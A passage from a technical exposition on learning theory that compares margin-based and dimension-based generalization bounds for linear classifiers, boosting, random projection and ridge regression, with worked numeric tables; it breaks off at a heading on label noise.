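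A small dimension can still improve the guarantee. Hanneke and Kontorovich give the best possible expected error for separable data, up to a constant, as min{d, (R/γ)²}/n, and the best possible excess risk for other data as its square root. If R/γ = 10, then (R/γ)² = 100, so the dimension gives a better guarantee than the margin when there are fifty features, but only the margin gives a useful one when there are fifty million.

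### Sharpening the bound

Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first such bounds in 1999, one for separable data and one for non-separable data, both with a factor of ln²n. In 2002 Bartlett and Mendelson used the Rademacher argument to remove the logarithms from the second bound, but this argument gives the slow rate even when every point attains the margin. McAllester's 2003 bound moves between the two rates as L changes, but has a term of order √(ln n/n) that remains when L is zero. Grønlund and colleagues removed that term in 2020 and proved a lower bound that almost matched their upper bound. Larsen and Schalburg closed the remaining gap in 2025.

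The table gives the amount each bound adds to L when R/γ = 10 and n = 1,000,000, with K = (R/γ)²/n. It sets all constants to 1 and omits the terms in δ, so the numbers serve to compare the formulas and are not guarantees.

| Bound | Amount added to L | L = 0 | L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor (1999) | K ln²n if L = 0, otherwise √(K ln²n) | 0.019 | 0.138 |
| Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) | √K | 0.010 | 0.010 |
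| McAllester (2003) | √(LK ln n) + K ln n + √(ln n/n) | 0.0051 | 0.017 |
| Grønlund and colleagues (2020) | √(LK ln n) + K ln n | 0.0014 | 0.013 |
| Larsen and Schalburg (2025) | √(LK ln(e/L)) + K ln(e/K) | 0.0010 | 0.0068 |

In the last column the formula from 2002 still beats the one from 2020, which was a hint that a better bound existed.

The 2025 theorem applies to any distribution whose feature vectors are no longer than R. There is a constant c such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the n training examples, every unit vector w and every margin γ between R/√n and R satisfy

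test error ≤ L + c√(L[(R/γ)² ln(e/L) + ln(e/δ)]/n) + c[(R/γ)² ln(en(γ/R)²) + ln(e/δ)]/n.

- L is the fraction of training points on which w has margin at most γ.
- The square root is the slow-rate term. It vanishes when L = 0, and its logarithm depends on L instead of n: ln(e/L) is 3.3 for L = 0.1, whatever the sample size.
- (R/γ)² ln(en(γ/R)²)/n is the fast-rate term, which remains when every point has the margin.
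- ln(e/δ)/n is the price of confidence. At n = 10,000 it is 0.0004 for δ = 0.05 and 0.0015 for δ = 0.000001.

Because the theorem covers every γ at once, we can choose γ after training. A larger γ raises L and lowers the other terms. Suppose n = 10,000 and R = 10, and a unit vector has margin above 0.2 on all points and above 1 on 98% of them. With c = 1 and the δ terms omitted, the bound falls from 0.60 at γ = 0.2 to 0.11 at γ = 1, even though 2% of the points miss the larger margin.

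Both the 2020 and the 2025 proofs project the data at random to fewer dimensions and round the weight vectors to a finite grid, which moves some points across the margin. Grønlund and colleagues (2020) account for this effect separately on the training data and on new data. Larsen and Schalburg (2025) improve the bound by showing that the two effects mostly cancel, because rounding affects a similar proportion of points in each.

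The matching lower bound shows that, for some distributions, there is a reasonable chance that some w has test error this high, up to the constant. Hanneke and Kontorovich's bound for separable data has no logarithm, which is consistent with the lower bound because the w there can be any of the possibly many vectors with margin γ on the training points. The logarithm can be avoided for particular vectors, including the maximum-margin vector and the one that the perceptron returns. In the running example, a guarantee for every w requires the logarithm, which is a factor of 5.6.

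### Boosting and the logarithm of d

Under a different norm constraint, the bound still depends weakly on d. Boosting algorithms such as AdaBoost combine many simple rules, each of which outputs +1 or −1, into a vote whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The margin θ of a point is the total weight of the rules that classify it correctly minus the total weight of those that do not, so it lies between −1 and 1. In 1998 Schapire and colleagues reported that AdaBoost's test error sometimes kept falling after the training error had reached zero, even though every further round added a rule. They found that the margins were still growing and proved a margin bound to explain the improvement.

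With d rules, the vote is a linear classifier with d features, each equal to +1 or −1. The feature vector has length √d, so the Euclidean bound gets looser with every added rule. Zhang's *Margin-based generalization error bounds for classification* instead requires the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1. This changes step 2 of the Rademacher derivation, where the largest ⟨w, s⟩ is now the largest absolute coordinate of s, which w reaches by putting all its weight on one rule.

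Each coordinate of s is a sum of n random signs and has a typical size of √n. The largest of d such sums is bigger, since there are more chances for an extreme value, but only by a logarithmic factor. Its expected size is at most √(2n ln(2d)), so the complexity is at most

√(2 ln(2d)/n).

For n = 10,000, this complexity is 0.039 with a thousand rules and 0.054 with a million, whereas the Euclidean calculation gives 0.32 and 10. Dividing either complexity by θ turns it into a margin bound, as before.

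The Euclidean bound can also be the better one. If each example has a single non-zero feature and the separator spreads its weight evenly over all d features, the sum of the absolute weights is √d times the Euclidean length of the weight vector, and the Euclidean bound is better by about that factor.

The logarithm of d, the number of rules, is unavoidable in margin bounds for voting classifiers. In *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, Larsen and Schalburg (2025) prove a bound of almost the same form as their Euclidean theorem, with (ln d)/θ² in place of (R/γ)². It matches a known lower bound except possibly when n is enormous compared with d. At θ = 0.1, (ln d)/θ² is 691 for a thousand rules and 1,382 for a million, so squaring the number of rules only doubles the data needed.

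If there are infinitely many rules, ln d is infinite, so Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, replace it with the VC dimension V of the rules. When every rule beats guessing by θ, AdaBoost reaches margins of order θ, and its error is at most of order V/(θ²n) times logarithmic factors. Unlike the maximum-margin classifier, AdaBoost cannot avoid the main logarithm, because on some distributions its error is larger by a factor of ln(θ²n/V). Høgsgaard and Larsen remove this factor from the expected error by training AdaBoost on three separate samples and taking a majority vote.

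## How much accuracy each task demands

Apart from constants and logarithms, the error bound for a classifier with margin γ on every training point is (R/γ)²/n, and the excess risk of least squares is σ²d/n. With σ² = 1, both have the form k/n. For least squares, k is d, the number of weights it fits. A linear classifier also has d weights, but its k is (R/γ)² because its predictions can be much less accurate. Random projection, which compresses d features into k, lets us measure how inaccurate they can be.

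### Compressing the features

Let A be a k × d matrix whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/k. Multiplying by A maps each feature vector x to Ax, which has k coordinates, and the weight vector w to Aw. The new prediction ⟨Aw, Ax⟩ is an average of k independent terms, each with mean ⟨w, x⟩, so it has mean ⟨w, x⟩ and variance (‖w‖²‖x‖² + ⟨w, x⟩²)/k. If w has length B and x has length R, the projection therefore changes the prediction by a random amount whose standard deviation is between BR/√k and √2·BR/√k.

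The disturbance does not depend on d. With B = R = 1 and k = 10,000, predictions move by about 0.01 whether the data had fifty thousand features or fifty million. Large disturbances are very rare. In the lecture notes *Dimensionality Reduction and Learning*, Kakade bounds the probability of a disturbance of ε or more by 4e^(−(ε² − ε³)k/4) for vectors of length at most 1. At k = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this is less than one in a billion.

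### A classifier needs a fixed k

Suppose a unit vector w separates the data with margin γ. The projection can change a point's label only if it moves the prediction by at least γ. A typical movement is R/√k, which equals γ when k = (R/γ)².

With R/γ = 10, this is k = 100. A point exactly at the margin then ends up on the wrong side about 16% of the time, which is too often. The rate falls to about 2.3% at k = 400 and 0.003% at k = 1,600. Once the projection preserves nearly all the labels, the problem is ordinary classification with k features, and the error is about k/n by the usual parameter count.

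Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, prove a general version. If the projection may add η to the error rate, k of order (R/γ)² ln(1/η) is enough. They trace the idea to papers from 1999 and 2002, which required the projection to preserve every label. As a result, k also grew with the logarithm of the number of possible data points, and the result did not cover continuous data.

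For a fixed η, the same k works for every n. But an error bound of order k/n requires η to shrink as n grows, which makes k grow logarithmically with n. In the 2020 margin bound of Grønlund and colleagues, whose proof Larsen and Schalburg retrace, k is about (R/γ)² ln(n(γ/R)²), up to a constant. With R/γ = 10, this expression is 460 for n = 10,000 and 921 for n = 1,000,000, so k only doubles when n increases a hundredfold.

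### In regression k must grow

Under the squared loss there is no threshold below which a disturbance is harmless. A disturbance of BR/√k adds about B²R²/k to the excess risk, however small it is. Fitting k weights by least squares adds about σ²k/n, as long as k is well below n. The total,

B²R²/k + σ²k/n,

is smallest at k = BR√n/σ, where the two parts are equal and add up to

2BRσ/√n.

This regression bound is dimension-free, but it shrinks more slowly than a margin bound because k has to keep growing. The table uses B = R = σ = 1 for regression and R/γ = 10 for classification.

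| Samples n | Best k | Squared disturbance | Cost of fitting k weights | Total excess risk | Margin bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.01% |

If we kept k at 100 with a million samples, the fitting error would fall to 0.0001, but the squared disturbance would remain 0.01. The total would be about five times the total at k = 1,000.

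Kakade derives the same rate up to logarithmic factors, with the average squared length of the feature vectors in place of R². According to *Random Projections For Large-Scale Regression* (2017), the first results on this method, called compressed least squares, came from Maillard and Munos in 2009. Kabán showed in 2014 that, for fixed design, the error from compression falls as 1/k while the error from fitting grows in proportion to k.

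The term B²R²/k can overstate the error from compression. If the data lie close to a subspace of r dimensions, a projection to somewhat more than r dimensions loses little. *On Principal Components Regression, Random Projections, and Column Subsampling* (2017) proves this for k of order r log n. The error is then at most a constant times ‖w\*‖² times the variance of the data outside the r directions in which they vary most.

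### A fixed tolerance

It may seem from these rates that classification escapes d and regression does not. But anyone who is content with a fixed excess risk η in regression also needs a number of samples that does not depend on d. Setting 2BRσ/√n equal to η gives

n = (2BRσ/η)².

Reducing excess risk tenfold in regression takes a hundred times as many samples, whereas reducing the error rate tenfold in classification takes ten times as many. In regression with B = R = σ = 1, an excess risk of 0.1 takes 400 samples and k = 20, and an excess risk of 0.01 takes 40,000 samples and k = 200. For a classifier with R/γ = 10, an error rate of 0.1 takes 1,000 samples and an error rate of 0.01 takes 10,000.

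Kamath and colleagues bound the required projection dimension k for both losses in a single lemma. For classification, k is of order B²R² ln(1/η), where B = 1/γ. For the squared loss, it is of order B²R²(ε + η)/η², where ε is the loss before the projection and η is the loss the projection may add. If ε is zero, this is B²R²/η. Reducing η from 0.01 to 0.0001 then doubles k for classification and multiplies it by 100 for the squared loss.

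### Ridge regression and its effective dimension

Ridge regression is much more common than compressing the features at random. It keeps the weights short by minimising the average squared training error plus λ‖w‖². It doesn't discard any features, but its effective dimension has the same role as k.

Kakade's lecture on ridge regression works this out for fixed design, one direction at a time. Rotate the features so that they are uncorrelated in the sample, and let λⱼ be the sample variance along direction j. Ridge regression takes the least-squares weight for that direction and multiplies it by λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ). At λ = 0.01, a direction with variance 1 keeps 99% of its weight and a direction with variance 0.0001 keeps 1%. The expected excess risk is

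(σ²/n) Σ (λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ))² + Σ wⱼ²λⱼ (λ/(λⱼ + λ))²,

where wⱼ is the true weight along direction j. The first sum comes from noise and the second from shrinking the weights. With λ = 0 the second sum vanishes and the first gives the familiar σ²d/n.

To get a bound without d, note that (λⱼ + λ)² is at least 4λⱼλ, and that the λⱼ add up to at most R². The noise part is therefore at most σ²R²/(4λn) and the shrinkage part at most λB²/4. With λ = σR/(B√n) the two are equal, and the excess risk is at most

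BRσ/(2√n).

This is a quarter of what random projection gave, or 0.005 in the example with n = 10,000. The rate itself cannot be improved in general. In an example of Kakade's, direction j has variance 1/j and squared true weight 1/j. With n = d = 10,000 and σ = 1, the best choice of λ gives an excess risk of about 0.02, compared with 1.0 for least squares. With n = d = 1,000,000, the best choice gives about 0.002.

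Kakade also shows that a simpler method has at most four times the excess risk of ridge regression with the same λ. The simpler method applies least squares to the directions with variance above λ and sets the weights of the others to zero, so its estimation error depends on the number of directions it keeps. The factor is four because ridge regression keeps at least half of the weight in each direction above the threshold and loses at least half in each direction below it. Risk depends on the squares of these fractions, so ridge regression has at least a quarter of the simpler method's risk in every direction.

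For new feature vectors, Mourtada and Rosasco (2022), in *An elementary analysis of ridge regression with random design*, define the effective dimension as

d_λ = Σ λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ),

where the λⱼ are now the variances in the population. They assume that the linear model is correct and that no feature vector is longer than R. The expected excess risk is then at most

(1 + R²/(λn))² λB² + (1 + R²/(λn)) σ²d_λ/n.

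Their proof treats the new point as one of n + 1 interchangeable points, much as the leave-one-out argument for the perceptron does.

Each term of d_λ is at most λⱼ/λ, so d_λ is at most R²/λ. At λ = σR/(B√n), this limit is BR√n/σ, which equals the best k for random projection. With B = R = σ = 1 and n = 10,000, λ is 0.01, the effective dimension is at most 100 and the bound is 0.0203.

When the variances fall off quickly, the effective dimension is much smaller than R²/λ. For example, if direction j has variance 1/j² and B = σ = 1, then at n = 10,000 the best λ is about 0.0018, the effective dimension is about 36 and the bound is about 0.006. At n = 1,000,000 the effective dimension is about 170 and the bound is about 0.00026. A hundred times as much data shrinks the bound by a factor of 23, between the factor of 10 for a 1/√n rate and the factor of 100 for a 1/n rate.

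These are upper bounds. Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, approximate the actual excess risk to within a factor close to 1, for any d and even for infinitely many features, provided that the features are well-behaved enough. In their formula the contribution of noise is σ²k/(n − k), with

k = Σ (λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ\*))².

The effective penalty λ\* is somewhat larger than λ and solves n(1 − λ/λ\*) = Σ λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ\*). In the example with variances 1/j² and n = 10,000, it exceeds λ by 0.4%. If d is below n, λ\* goes to zero with λ, and k becomes d. The formula then becomes σ²d/(n − d), almost the same as the exact result for least squares with Gaussian features.

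### When least squares overtakes the dimension-free bound

For a fixed d, σ²d/n eventually falls below 2BRσ/√n, since it shrinks faster. The two are equal at

n = (σd/(2BR))².

| Parameters d, with B = R = σ = 1 | Sample size where the two are equal | Excess risk there |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,500 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 0.004 |
| 1,000,000 | 250 billion | 0.000004 |

With a thousand features and n = 10,000, the dimension-free bound is 0.02, while least squares has an error of about 0.1. At n = 1,000,000, least squares is better, with 0.001 against 0.002. With a million features, least squares would need an implausible amount of data to match the dimension-free bound.

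The comparison sets the risk of least squares against a guarantee for ridge regression with one particular penalty, but a person using ridge regression can lower the penalty as the sample grows. At λ = R²/n, Mourtada and Rosasco's bound is at most (4B²R² + 2σ²d)/n, because the effective dimension never exceeds d. Ridge regression with a suitable penalty therefore achieves the better of the two rates, up to constants.

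### Shamir's bound for the squared loss

So far the linear model was correct and the noise had variance σ². Shamir (2014), in *The Sample Complexity of Learning Linear Predictors with the Squared Loss*, drops both assumptions. The only conditions are that feature vectors have length at most 1 and that responses lie between −Y and Y. The goal is to predict almost as well as the best weight vector of length at most B, where B ≥ 2Y. For every d and n, and every algorithm that returns a linear predictor, there is a distribution on which the expected excess risk is at least

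c · min{ Y², (B² + dY²)/n, BY/√n },

where c is a universal constant. Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Suboptimality of Constrained Least Squares and Improvements via Non-Linear Predictors*, add that the proof works only if the algorithm's own weight vector also has length at most B.

Known methods match each of the three terms, up to a logarithm:

- Always predicting zero costs at most Y². This is the smallest term when n is below (B/Y)².
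- A method called mirror descent has excess risk of order BY/√n, which is the smallest term when n lies between (B/Y)² and (B/Y + dY/B)².
- For larger n the smallest term is (B² + dY²)/n. The Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster, a variant of ridge regression that includes the new feature vector in the sample covariance before it predicts, achieves this up to a logarithm.

The table shows the three terms for Y = 1, B = 10 and d = 10,000.

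| Samples n | Y² | BY/√n | (B² + dY²)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **1** | 1.4 | 202 |
| 10,000 | 1 | **0.1** | 1.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | **0.01** | 0.0101 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 | 0.001 | **0.0001** |

The middle column is 2BRσ/√n without the factor of 2, with R = 1 and Y in place of σ. For least squares constrained to weight vectors of length at most B, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy obtain a term of order BRσ/√n, where σ² is now the expected squared loss of the best such vector. The slow dimension-free rate therefore holds even when the linear model is wrong. For sample sizes in the middle range, no algorithm that obeys the norm constraint can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

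The term B²/n appears even with a single feature, which is surprising because the length of w\* has no effect on the excess risk of ordinary least squares when the linear model is correct. Shamir's proof compares two distributions. In both, y always equals Y, and x is usually either 0 or the small value Y/B, for which the right weight is B. In one of them, x also equals 1 with probability 1/(3n). About 72% of samples of size n from that distribution contain no such point, and the algorithm can't use those samples to distinguish the two distributions. If it chooses the weight B, it predicts B instead of Y at x = 1, which adds (B − Y)²/(3n) to the expected loss. A smaller weight adds about as much expected loss under the other distribution.

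Shamir conjectured that constrained least squares also achieves the bound. Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy disproved this with a distribution on which its excess risk is of order d^(3/2)/n rather than the bound's d/n. Most of the feature vectors in their example have many non-zero entries, but a few have hardly any. Those few have high leverage, so the fit follows the noise at those points. They also show that a modified Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster has excess risk of order dY²/n for every distribution of the features, with no dependence on B. This is possible because its predictions are not a linear function of x.

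### Comparison with predicting zero

A bound on the excess risk is useful only if it is smaller than the excess risk of always predicting zero. I will call the latter the signal. It equals w\*ᵀΣw\*, the variance of the noiseless responses when the features have mean zero. Depending on the problem, a bound of 0.02 can be much smaller or much larger than the signal.

Take d = 1,000 uncorrelated features, each with variance 1/1,000, so that the total variance is 1, and let B = σ = 1. The signal is then only 0.001, because B limits the total length of w\*. At n = 10,000, the dimension-free bound is 0.02, twenty times the signal, and least squares has an excess risk of about 0.1. Ayme and Loureiro's result implies that if w\* points in a random direction, every method whose predictions are linear in the training responses has an average excess risk of at least 0.00099, so with 10,000 samples these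 methods improve on predicting zero by at most 1%.

More data does not make the bound useful in this example. The bound falls below the signal at n = 4,000,000, but by then the excess risk of least squares is about 0.00025, a quarter of the bound. The same happens for any d when all directions have equal variance. Predicting zero has excess risk B²R²/d, and least squares has excess risk of about σ²d/n. The smaller of two numbers is never above their geometric mean, which here is BRσ/√n, half the dimension-free bound, so at least one of the two methods always has excess risk below the bound.

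Suppose instead that one direction has half of the total variance, the other half is spread evenly over the remaining 999, and w\* points along the strong direction. B, R, σ and d are unchanged, so the bound is still 0.02 at n = 10,000. But the signal is now 0.5, so the bound guarantees that ridge regression captures at least 96% of it, without needing that direction as an input. At λ = 0.01 the effective dimension is about 49.

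Limiting the signal alone cannot replace the norm constraint. Ayme and Loureiro consider true weights for which every direction contributes equally to the signal on average. When d is larger than n + 2, the excess risk is at least a fraction 1 − (n + 2)/d of the signal, even with noiseless responses. With 10,000 samples and a million features, that is at least about 99% of the signal. They conclude that the true weights must line up with the directions in which the data vary most.

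The effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, separates the two examples. It is 1,000 when all directions have equal variance and 2 when one direction has half of the variance. Noskov, Puchkin and Spokoiny (2025) prove bounds that depend on the effective rank and make no assumption about d in *Dimension-free bounds in high-dimensional linear regression via error-in-operator approach*. Their method estimates the covariance of the features together with the weights, so it has d² + 2d unknowns, or about a million for d = 1,000. With suitable penalties, the extra unknowns do not increase the effective dimension. The theorem requires n to be at least four times the square of the effective rank, which is 4,000,000 in the example with equal variances. It also requires n to be more than 4,096 times the effective rank, so even the example with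 an effective rank of 2 needs more than 8,192 samples.

### The norm constraint removes d, and the margin speeds up the rate

The norm constraint makes a bound dimension-free, regardless of whether the task is to predict numbers or labels. Ridge regression predicts numbers and has a dimension-free bound, while the bound for a linear classifier without a margin contains the dimension d. The difference in rates has another cause, which can be seen when regression has no noise.

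With σ = 0, fitting more weights adds no error, so k can be as large as n and the squared disturbance B²R²/k falls to B²R²/n. Mourtada and Rosasco's bound for ridge regression gives the same rate, since it is at most 4B²R²/n at λ = R²/n. This rate is the best possible up to a constant, because Ayme and Loureiro's lower bound is about B²R²/(4n) with d = 2n features of equal variance.

The table sets B = 1/γ for classification and leaves out constants and logarithms.

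| Task | No norm constraint | Norm constraint B |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with noise | σ²d/n | BRσ/√n |
| Regression without noise | 0 if n ≥ d, otherwise no finite worst case | B²R²/n |
| Classification, many points short of the margin | √(d/n) | BR/√n |
| Classification, every point has the margin | d/n | B²R²/n |

Under a norm constraint, classification with a margin γ on every point has the same rate as regression without noise. The classifier can reach this rate even with predictions that are off by almost γ, because an error smaller than the margin leaves the label correct. If a fixed share of the points falls short of the margin, errors smaller than γ can misclassify those points, and the rate slows to 1/√n, as it does in regression with noise.

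## How dimension returns through the margin

The margin bound (R/γ)²/n does not contain the number of features, d, but R/γ can grow with d. In some datasets (R/γ)² is nearly equal to d, while in others it stays the same as d increases.

### Gaussian features and two clusters

Suppose the features are independent standard Gaussians and the label is the sign of the first one. The squared length of a feature vector is the sum of d squares, each with mean 1, so R² is about d. The separator that uses only the first feature leaves each point at distance |x₁| from the boundary, and this distance averages about 0.8 for any d. If we take γ = 1 as a typical margin, (R/γ)²/n is about d/n.

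Suppose instead that the points scatter around two equally likely centres, one for each label, on opposite sides of the boundary and each at distance 2 from it. The noise around each centre has a total variance of 96, divided equally among the d directions, so R² is about 2² + 96 = 100 for every d. Only the noise at right angles to the boundary affects a point's margin, and its variance is 96/d. This variance shrinks as d grows, and soon every point has a margin of at least 1.

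The table uses n = 10,000 and γ = 1.

| Parameters d | Gaussian features: (R/γ)²/n | Two clusters: (R/γ)²/n | Two clusters: share of points short of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.06% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 1% | practically none |

With Gaussian features, 68% of the points have a margin below γ = 1 at every d, and a margin bound has to add that share. At d = 100, lowering γ to 0.1 reduces the share to 8% but raises (R/γ)²/n from 1% to 100%. If we set the constant in Larsen and Schalburg's theorem to 1 and leave out the δ terms, the bound for this separator is at least 0.72 for every γ. If each feature is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, every point has a margin of exactly 1 and a squared length of exactly d. No points then fall below γ = 1, but (R/γ)²/n is still d/n.

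The margin bound for the clusters is constant but loose. At d = 5,000, a classifier whose weight vector is a single training point multiplied by its label is wrong on only about 0.2% of new points.

Whether extra features raise R/γ therefore depends on what they contain. Scanning a photograph at twice the resolution quadruples the number of pixels, but if the new pixels mostly repeat their neighbours, R and γ both double and their ratio stays the same. Features that vary independently raise R, but they raise γ only if they help to separate the classes.

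### The cost of having no margin

With Gaussian features, the dependence on d is not an artefact of the margin bound. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, prove that for every mean-zero log-concave distribution, including Gaussians, any algorithm needs on the order of d/ε random examples to reach an error rate of ε. They also prove that this many examples is enough for any linear classifier that makes no training errors. At d = 100 and n = 10,000, the true error is therefore of order 0.01, far below the 0.72 from the margin bound.

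For general distributions, a short argument gives the classical lower bound of order d/n, which goes back to Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989). Take d perpendicular feature vectors of length R. A hyperplane through the origin can give them any combination of labels, so suppose the labels are chosen by coin flips. Suppose also that d − 1 of the vectors each appear with probability 1/n and the remaining one appears otherwise. A sample of size n misses any particular rare vector with probability about 37%. An algorithm can only guess the label of a missed vector, and it is wrong half the time. The expected error is therefore at least about 0.18(d − 1)/n, or 9% for d = 5,000 and n = 10,000.

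The worst classifier with no training errors can have an error larger than order d/n by a logarithmic factor. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (Kontorovich and Larsen, 2026) constructs distributions on which some such classifier has an error of order d ln(n/d)/n, with a probability that does not shrink as n grows. This matches the general upper bound for classes of VC dimension d + 1. Balcan and Long's result rules out the logarithm for Gaussian features.

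The perpendicular vectors also connect d with the margin. As in the perceptron example with 100 such vectors, the widest margin for all d of them gives (R/γ)² = d. If we insist on a wider margin, only (R/γ)² of the vectors can take every combination of labels. The largest number of points that can do so with margin γ is the fat-shattering dimension. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) bounds it both by d + 1 and by (R/γ)² + 1, with (R/γ)² rounded up. Apart from the small additions, the complexity of the problem is thus at most the minimum that already appeared in Hanneke and Kontorovich's rates:

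min(d, (R/γ)²).

*Learning a hyperplane classifier by minimizing an exact bound on the VC dimension* (2014) credits a bound of this form to Vapnik. In that paper, R is the radius of the smallest sphere enclosing the data, so shifting all the points by the same vector leaves the bound unchanged.

### The margin-adapted dimension

The smaller of d and (R/γ)² is still too large when a few directions have most of the variance. *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning* (Sabato, Srebro and Tishby, 2013) gives an example with 1,001 independent features of mean zero. The first has variance 1,000 and each of the others has variance 0.001. With γ = 1, both d and the average of (R/γ)² are 1,001. But the first feature accounts for only one parameter, however large its variance. The other thousand have a total variance of 1, which is too little to fit many labels with a margin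 of 1.

Their margin-adapted dimension counts the strong directions and measures the others by their variance. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d be the variances along the principal directions of the data, measured around the origin. The margin-adapted dimension k_γ is the smallest k for which

λ_{k+1} + … + λ_d ≤ γ²k.

In the example with 1,001 features, k₁ is 1. A second example has ten directions of variance 100 and 10,000 directions of variance 0.001, so d = 10,010 and the average squared length is 1,010. At γ = 1, leaving out the ten strong directions reduces the total variance to 10, which equals γ²k, so k₁ = 10. Leaving out only nine would leave a total variance of 110, well above the γ²k = 9 allowed.

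| Margin γ | Average squared length / γ² | Minimum of this and d | Margin-adapted dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 253 | 253 | 10 |
| 1 | 1,010 | 1,010 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4,040 | 4,040 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 101,000 | 10,010 | 910 |

As γ shrinks, the weak directions become usable and the margin-adapted dimension rises towards d.

For standard Gaussian features, the definition gives k_γ = d/(1 + γ²), rounded up, which is about 0.8d at γ = 0.5. For the two clusters with γ = 1, k_γ is at most 96 for every d.

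Sabato and colleagues study algorithms that choose the unit weight vector with the fewest training points at margin γ or less. Let L\* be the smallest share of the whole distribution that any unit vector leaves at margin γ or less.

- Upper bound: for every distribution, a number of samples of order k_γ/ε², up to logarithms, brings the test error to within ε of L\*.
- Lower bound: at least βk_γ − C samples are necessary for any ε below 1/2 − L\*. This holds for data whose coordinates, in some set of perpendicular axes, are independent and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, relative to their variance. All mean-zero Gaussian distributions qualify, and so does the uniform distribution on the corners of a box centred at the origin. The constants β and C depend only on how heavy the tails are.

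The lower bound doesn't contain ε, so the two match only when the target error is a constant such as 10%.

The upper bound uses a limit on how many points can take every combination of labels with margin γ. *Tight Sample Complexity of Large-Margin Learning* (2010) shows that this number is at most 1.5(ℓ²/γ² + k + 1) if no point is longer than ℓ once we ignore k directions. The lower bound uses a sample that can take every combination of labels with margin γ. The labels of one half of such a sample don't restrict those of the other half, so an algorithm can satisfy the margin on the half it has seen and still be wrong on at least half of all new points.

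The lower bound therefore applies to the worst large-margin classifier, and a method that uses the data differently can need far fewer samples. Sabato and colleagues compare the two cases on a pair of Gaussian clusters with unit variance in every direction and centres 2v apart. A guarantee for all large-margin classifiers needs on the order of d/v² samples, up to logarithmic factors. Averaging each cluster and assigning new points to the nearest average needs only on the order of d/v⁴, provided that v is large and d is much larger than v⁴. For v = 10 and d = 1,000,000, that is 10,000 samples versus 100, before constants.

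The norm constraint from boosting can also require far fewer samples than the Euclidean margin. If the features are bounded and the label is the sign of one of them, it requires on the order of ln d samples rather than d.

For data outside the family in the lower bound, variances alone do not determine how many samples are needed. Sabato and colleagues construct two distributions with the same covariance, where the label is the sign of the first feature. One requires a number of samples proportional to d. In the other, half of the points are zero in every feature except the first, which is +1 or −1. Only the correct unit vector has a margin of 1 on such a point, so one such point is enough to identify it, and seven samples include at least one with probability above 99%.

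### A wide margin on random labels

When d is larger than n, a linear classifier can usually separate the training data whatever the labels are, and the margin can become very wide. Muthukumar and colleagues tested whether this margin predicts the test error. They fixed n at 32, increased d and trained maximum-margin classifiers on two kinds of features:

- Isotropic features are independent standard Gaussians, and the label is the sign of one of them.
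- Weak features are noisy copies of one hidden Gaussian number. Each feature adds its own independent noise to that number, and the label is the number's sign.

The margin of the unit-length separator grew with d for both isotropic and weak features. Adding isotropic features raised the test error because they are irrelevant to the label, while adding weak features lowered it because they help average out the noise. The margin bound barely changed in either case and stayed above 1.

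They used Bartlett and Mendelson's bound from 2002 and left out its confidence term. On separable data its leading term is

4√(‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖²)/(γn),

where γ is again the margin of a unit vector. For isotropic features, the sum of the squared lengths is about nd. To find γ, consider the minimum-norm interpolator, which is the shortest w with ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ = yᵢ for every training point. Its squared length is yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. When d is much larger than n, the feature vectors are nearly perpendicular and have squared lengths close to d, so XXᵀ is close to d times the identity and the squared length of w is about n/d. Dividing w by its length turns every margin from 1 into √(d/n). The leading term is then

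4 × √(nd)/(√(d/n) × n) = 4.

The number of features d cancels because R and γ both grow like √d. The number of samples n also cancels because (R/γ)² is about n. The bound is therefore about 4 for both 32 and 32,000 samples, as long as d is much larger than n.

This calculation uses the interpolator in place of the maximum-margin classifier. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that, for isotropic features, the two coincide with probability at least 1 − 2/n when d exceeds 10n ln n + n − 1, which is about 1,140 features for n = 32. When they coincide, all training points lie at the same distance from the boundary.

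The derivation of γ didn't depend on what the labels mean. For labels that are independent of the features, such as coin flips, the paper's results on Gaussian matrices imply that the squared margin is exactly a chi-squared variable with d − n + 1 degrees of freedom, divided by n. At n = 32 and d = 2,000, the margin is about 7.84, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The true labels are slightly easier to fit because they correlate with one of the features. This reduces the interpolator's squared length by about 1% and widens the margin to about 7.88. The difference is well within the random variation.

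Every classifier has an error of 50% on coin-flip labels. A bound that holds for all distributions and depends only on n, the margin and the lengths of the feature vectors must cover this case, so even with better constants it can't guarantee an error much below 50% for the true labels either. Well-known experiments that trained neural networks on random labels rely on similar reasoning. With isotropic features, such a bound would be roughly right, because at d = 2,000 the fitted vector has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the true one, which makes the error about 47%. With weak features, the classifier does learn, but the margin bound doesn't reflect this. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore calculate the error directly, from how much of the true signal survives in the fitted weights and how much the other features contaminate the predictions.

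### Label noise

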